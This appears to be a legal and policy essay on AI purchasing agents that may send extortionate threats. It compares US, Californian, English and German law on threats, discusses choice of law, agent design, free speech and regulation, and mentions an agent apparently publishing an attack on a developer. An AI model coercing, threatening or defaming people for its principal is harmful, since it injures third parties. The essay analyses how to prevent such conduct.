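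Open weights can protect people from coercion. A small supplier could run a model on its own computer to screen messages for threats, without sending its private emails to another company. When negotiating with a large customer, it could also use an agent that the customer's AI provider doesn't control.

Krywko quotes one critic of open models, Dean Ball, as warning that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". Ball proposed the private certification scheme discussed earlier and now works for OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in this argument, just as Mozilla has an interest in the opposite one.

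The strongest objection to a mandate is that it could leave a few large firms in charge of how everyone's agents behave. Suppose lawyers, staff and paperwork cost a developer $3 million for each approved model. If the model handles 3 billion negotiations, that comes to a tenth of a cent each. A small developer whose model handles 3 million would pay $1 each, and might give up. People make thousands of modified versions of popular open models, and few would be worth getting approved even at a much lower cost.

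The tests needn't be expensive. At 10 cents each, the 30,000 simulated negotiations needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 would cost $3,000. A regulator could run them free of charge and keep the paperwork short. Requiring dispositions to survive deliberate attempts to remove them, however, would end open release. The objection is therefore much stronger against that requirement than against a simple test for businesses that use agents to deal with strangers.

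Legislators could also exempt small users, such as anyone whose agents send fewer than 100,000 messages a year. That would exempt most researchers and hobbyists, but it would probably have exempted Rathbun's operator too, in which case Shambaugh would still have needed GitHub's records and a defamation lawyer.

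## One model, many legal systems

A purchasing agent can send the same message to suppliers in Los Angeles, Leeds and Munich, where the laws on threats differ. Courts decide which country's law applies to each dispute, but a developer that trains one model for every market has to choose a standard before any dispute arises.

### A threat to report a breach, in five places

Message (c), the offer to keep quiet about a real labelling breach in return for a 15% discount, is probably a crime in all three cities, at least if a person typed it. The law differs between them when the demand is more reasonable. Suppose the retailer has already bought the mislabelled stock, and the message is a threat to report the breach unless the supplier refunds the price.

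Under US federal law, the reasoning in *United States v. Jackson* would usually protect the refund demand, because the buyer has a claim and the threat is connected to it. But section 873 of the federal criminal code makes it a separate crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, to demand anything of value in exchange for not reporting a violation of federal law. Shipping misbranded food between states violates federal law, and section 873 contains no exception for buyers who only want their own money back. A court might read in such an exception, as the Second Circuit read "wrongful" into section 875(d), but the point is unsettled.

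California is stricter about threats to report a crime. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), a lawyer demanded a settlement from the dancer Michael Flatley and threatened to publicise a rape accusation and go to the authorities. The state's supreme court held that this was extortion, and repeated an older rule that such a threat can be extortion even if the accusation is true and the money is due. If the mislabelling is a crime, as it often is for food, the refund demand could be extortion in Los Angeles. New York gives people charged with coercion a defence if they reasonably believed the accusation and wanted only to have the wrong put right.

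In Leeds, whether the threat is a crime depends on whether the buyer sincerely thought it was a proper way to get a refund. In Munich, it depends on how a judge sees the connection between the threat and the demand. According to the English translation of the German Criminal Code from juris, a legal information service, section 240 punishes anyone who uses force or a threat of serious harm to make a person do, accept or refrain from something. The maximum sentence is three years. Section 253, on extortion, applies when the coercion also damages someone's assets for the sake of wrongful enrichment, and raises the maximum to five years. Under both sections, a threat is unlawful only if it is "reprehensible" in relation to its aim.

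Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that test to a mass mailing in a 2013 decision, HRRS's *BGH 1 StR 162/13* (2014). A businessman had charged people for prize draw entries he never made. When their banks returned the payments, a lawyer drafted reminder letters for him. One version demanded €143.20 and added that the client reserved the right to ask prosecutors to look into suspected fraud. The business sent nearly 43,000 letters and took in about €860,000. The two men had agreed never to sue or report anyone who refused to pay.

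The court upheld the lawyer's conviction for attempted coercion. It held that a threat is reprehensible if the combination of means and end is "socially intolerable", and that the lawyer had used his professional standing to make people pay whether or not they owed anything. The trial court had not found that he knew the claims were false. It convicted him only of an attempt because it couldn't tell which customers had paid for fear of prosecution and which had paid simply because a lawyer wrote to them.

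An operator who sets up an agent to send thousands of demands is in a fairly similar position, except that the lawyer wrote his threat himself and the operator may never have seen the agent's. Careful wording would also be a weak defence under the ruling. The letter described only what the client might do, but the court considered how a recipient would read it and found that the lawyer was claiming control over whether the client would act. An agent that writes "my principal may feel obliged to inform the regulator" would probably be making a threat too.

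German courts also look for a connection between the threat and the claim. The law firm LHR's article *Deliver the goods or I will report you* describes a tax official whose new television was late. He threatened to contact his colleagues in the tax authorities unless the seller delivered it by a set date, and a court issued a temporary injunction forbidding the threat. He had a right to the television, but the seller's taxes had nothing to do with the delivery. Swiss law seems similar, since under a Zurich decision in Omnilex's *Versuchte Nötigung*, even threatening a lawful act, such as filing a criminal complaint, can be coercion.

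Unlike a refund for the mislabelled goods, a discount on next year's orders lacks the necessary connection to the labels. Even so, a German prosecutor might have trouble proving extortion. If the discounted price still matches the goods' market value, the supplier may have suffered no damage to its assets, and only the lesser offence of coercion would remain. The retailer could also argue that a business should be able to withstand a threat to involve regulators, because under the 2013 decision some people can be expected to stand up to a threat, often because of their jobs. That argument is weak when the breach is real and an investigation would follow.

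| Where the law applies | Report the breach unless the price falls 15% | Report the breach unless the supplier refunds the faulty stock |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Likely a crime | Probably lawful under *Jackson*, unsettled under section 873 |
| California | Likely a crime | Likely a crime if the breach is one |
| New York | A crime if the breach is one and the supplier gives in | A defence is available |
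| England | Likely a crime, depending on the buyer's beliefs | Usually lawful |
| Germany | Likely coercion, possibly extortion | Usually lawful |

### How courts choose the law

Criminal courts apply only their own country's law, but several countries may have jurisdiction over the same message. English courts can try a blackmailer who sends a demand into England from abroad. A threat sent from Los Angeles to Leeds could therefore break Californian, federal and English law at once.

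Civil courts often apply foreign law. EU countries share two regulations for deciding which country's law applies, Rome I for contracts and Rome II for civil wrongs. Each American state has its own rules, though many follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*.

| Dispute | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that names a governing law | That law, though consumers keep the basic protections of their home country | Usually that law, unless it has no reasonable link to the deal or offends a fundamental policy of the state whose law would otherwise apply |
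| A sale of goods that names none | Usually the law of the seller's country | In many states, the law of the place with the most significant relationship to the deal |
| A civil wrong | Usually the law of the country where the damage occurs | In many states, the place with the most significant relationship; in others, the place of the injury |

Suppose the retailer is in Los Angeles, the supplier is in Munich, and the contract names no governing law. A German court would probably apply German law to the supplier's claim of duress. Germany's Civil Code gives a party a year after the pressure ends to cancel an agreement it made because of an unlawful threat, and the party doesn't have to prove that it had no reasonable alternative. If the retailer's standard terms name English law, the supplier has to prove duress under the much narrower English doctrine. The retailer's choice of law can therefore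 determine whether a threat undoes the contract, though American courts may ignore a choice-of-law clause that was itself the product of duress.

Under Rome II, a German court would also apply German law on civil wrongs if the supplier lost its money in Munich, wherever the agent's server was. But Rome II doesn't cover defamation or invasions of privacy. If the agent had published a supplier's private email, each country's courts would use their own rules to choose which law applied.

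The supplier may win in Munich and still not collect any money. Other EU countries enforce a German judgment almost automatically, but to enforce it in California the supplier would have to bring a second case, in which the retailer could dispute the German court's jurisdiction. The EU's simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 applies only between member states.

Prosecutors have similar difficulties, since countries usually extradite people only for conduct that both countries treat as a crime. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect, would help countries exchange electronic evidence of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. German extortion and English blackmail meet that condition, but German coercion and the offence in section 875(d) do not. A German prosecutor who could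 prove only coercion might not be able to use the convention to get the agent's messages from abroad.

### Three designs for an agent that works everywhere

Punishing coercion afterwards is slow, but it lets a court apply Californian law to one message and German law to the next without reconciling them. A trained disposition applies wherever the model is used. If a developer trains a model never to threaten to report a business unless it gives a refund, because that may be a crime in California, the model will be just as reluctant to do so in New York, where a customer might have a good defence.

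A developer could accept that drawback and train the model to follow the strictest rule in any market. It could instead train the model to refrain only from threats that are plainly criminal almost everywhere, or to find and apply local law as it works.

To compare the designs, suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund disputes, and a threat to report the breach would be a crime in 2,000 of them. The agent makes the threat whenever its design allows it. The last two rows assume that the agent identifies the local law correctly 95% of the time.

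| Design | Criminal threats sent | Lawful threats withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | 0 | 8,000 |
| Shared core | 2,000 | 0 |
| Local law | 100 | 400 |
| Local law, when a tenth of retailers in the strict places give a false location | 280 | 400 |

The strictest rule prevents every criminal threat in the example but makes the agent much less useful to customers with honest complaints. It also lets one legislature decide how agents behave everywhere. If one country made it a crime to accuse officials of corruption, an agent trained this way could not help someone in another country threaten to report an official for taking bribes.

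Sometimes no rule is the strictest, because two laws require opposite things. In 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group made about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled an Iranian bank's phone contracts. An EU regulation forbids European firms to comply with those sanctions, and in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) the EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on that ban in a civil case. A purchasing agent for the European arm of an American retailer could face the same conflict if American law required it to stop buying from an Iranian supplier and European law forbade it to stop for that reason.

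A shared core of prohibitions avoids most conflicts between legal systems, because hardly any law requires conduct such as blackmail. It would cover the threat in message (d) to publish a private email unless the price falls, and the blackmail of the hotelier in Boeglin's example of a booking assistant. But it leaves out anything that even one important market allows, so it covers less as more countries are included.

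The core may also be smaller than it looks. If a person had offered to withhold the attack on Scott Shambaugh in return for his accepting the code, the offer could be attempted coercion in Germany and New York, but not blackmail in England. The core therefore excludes threats to someone's reputation made to obtain something other than property.

In the example, applying local law gives the best figures only because the agent usually knows where it is and what the law there requires. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. They suggest that an agent could use location data, contract terms and regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which place's law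 applies.

That choice determines how easily a retailer can avoid strict laws on threats. If the server's location determined which law applied, a retailer could write to suppliers in Munich using an agent run from a country with weak laws. Using the recipient's location removes that advantage. The safest rule would be for the agent to check the law of both the retailer's and the supplier's home countries and follow the stricter one, since prosecutors in either place might bring a case. The agent would then compare two legal systems instead of two hundred, and could refer the message to its principal when the two conflict or when it can't tell where the supplier is.

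Testing a model against local law is also harder. To support a limit of 1 threat in 10,000 negotiations separately in each of the 50 US states and 27 EU countries, regulators would need about 2.3 million test runs without a threat, instead of 30,000. At 10 cents each, the runs would cost about $231,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Agreeing on the right answers under 77 legal systems would be much harder, because no single court can resolve a disagreement between California and Germany.

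A developer can combine two of the designs by training the model firmly against the shared core and having it look up local law for everything else. A mistake about local law, or a false location, would then affect borderline messages like (c) but wouldn't make the agent willing to send (d).

### Free speech and mandates in the United States

A mandate on what a model writes may also be challenged as a regulation of speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution doesn't protect extortion or true threats (serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence). In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that punishing someone for a true threat requires showing that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as a threat. A purchasing agent's messages rarely involve violence, so the extortion exception is the important one here.

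A mandate limited to extortionate messages has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, but any test will also discourage some lawful bargaining. A state could defend that side effect by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see the material, but the court considered the burden on them incidental to keeping it from children, who have no such right. Opponents would reply that the ruling depended on protecting children and offers little support for restricting bargaining over discounts.

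A broader mandate against pressuring or embarrassing people would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a community group accused an estate agent of exploiting racial fears to make people sell their homes. It handed out leaflets in the suburb where he lived and would stop if he signed an agreement. The Supreme Court threw out an order against the leaflets, holding that they were still protected even though the group meant them to be coercive. An AI agent that kept publishing honest criticism of a firm until the firm changed its practices would be doing much the same for its principal. The opinions in Rathbun's post might have similar protection.

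Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), a federal judge in California relied on free-speech grounds to strike down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content, so AI-generated content isn't automatically outside the First Amendment.

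Scholars also disagree about whether a model's output is protected speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the output isn't any person's communication, because the model's developers don't choose or even foresee what it will write. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the rights of developers, users and listeners often protect it. The second view fits a retailer that adopts its agent's messages as its own. But those messages mostly propose a sale or a price, and American courts give commercial speech less protection than political speech.

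A law that kept a model off the market until it passed a test would face a further objection, because courts distrust rules that require official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required states that licensed films to decide quickly, provide prompt court review, and bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. If courts treated models like films, a regulator that took a year to grade a bargaining test could lose in court even if the test was sound.

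Disclosure rules can also be challenged in court. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing partly that the law compels speech. A regulator that wants to see how a developer trained a model not to threaten people would face less legal risk if it kept the records confidential.

### Coordination between governments

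American states have acted first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. If a state added a bargaining test to such a law, it could affect developers everywhere. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

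Congress could override such laws, but its proposals have moved away from doing so. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that by December, none of the three main federal bills would displace stronger state laws. Obernolte's name isn't on Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act.

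All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. If any of these bills passed in its present form, California could still set a stricter limit on threats. A developer that didn't want to maintain a separate model for California would then have to train all its American models to meet California's rule.

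The executive branch may challenge state AI laws even if Congress does not override them. AI Law Wiki lists a Justice Department task force created in January 2026 to contest state AI laws that the department considers unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported in March that the Commerce Department was due to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which could lead to further challenges. A state law against AI agents that commit extortion would be awkward to challenge, since extortion is already a federal crime.

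International agreements are much weaker. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. A retailer's use of a purchasing agent is the kind of activity such exemptions leave out.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 includes companies but isn't binding. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and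 Meta did not sign. China's absence matters especially for open models, because the best ones come from Chinese companies.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which states would agree on a treaty and deploy agents that follow instructions except where an action would breach the treaty's text. The states could use the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. A short treaty against threatening to reveal secrets unless paid could give developers in every country the same wording to train on and the same interpretation, both of which the shared core lacks today.

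Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that such agents would make states' promises verifiable with less intrusive monitoring. This would require tests that show how an agent behaves when nobody is checking, which current tests often can't do. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, such as a ministry's purchasing agent.

Maas and Olasunkanmi do mention one idea that could reach private agents. Middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on agents meeting certain standards. If Germany and its neighbours required this of any agent that negotiates with their firms, an American retailer that wanted to buy from a supplier in Munich would have to comply, wherever its model came from. But someone who only wanted to extort money from the supplier could do so by email, without access to the market.
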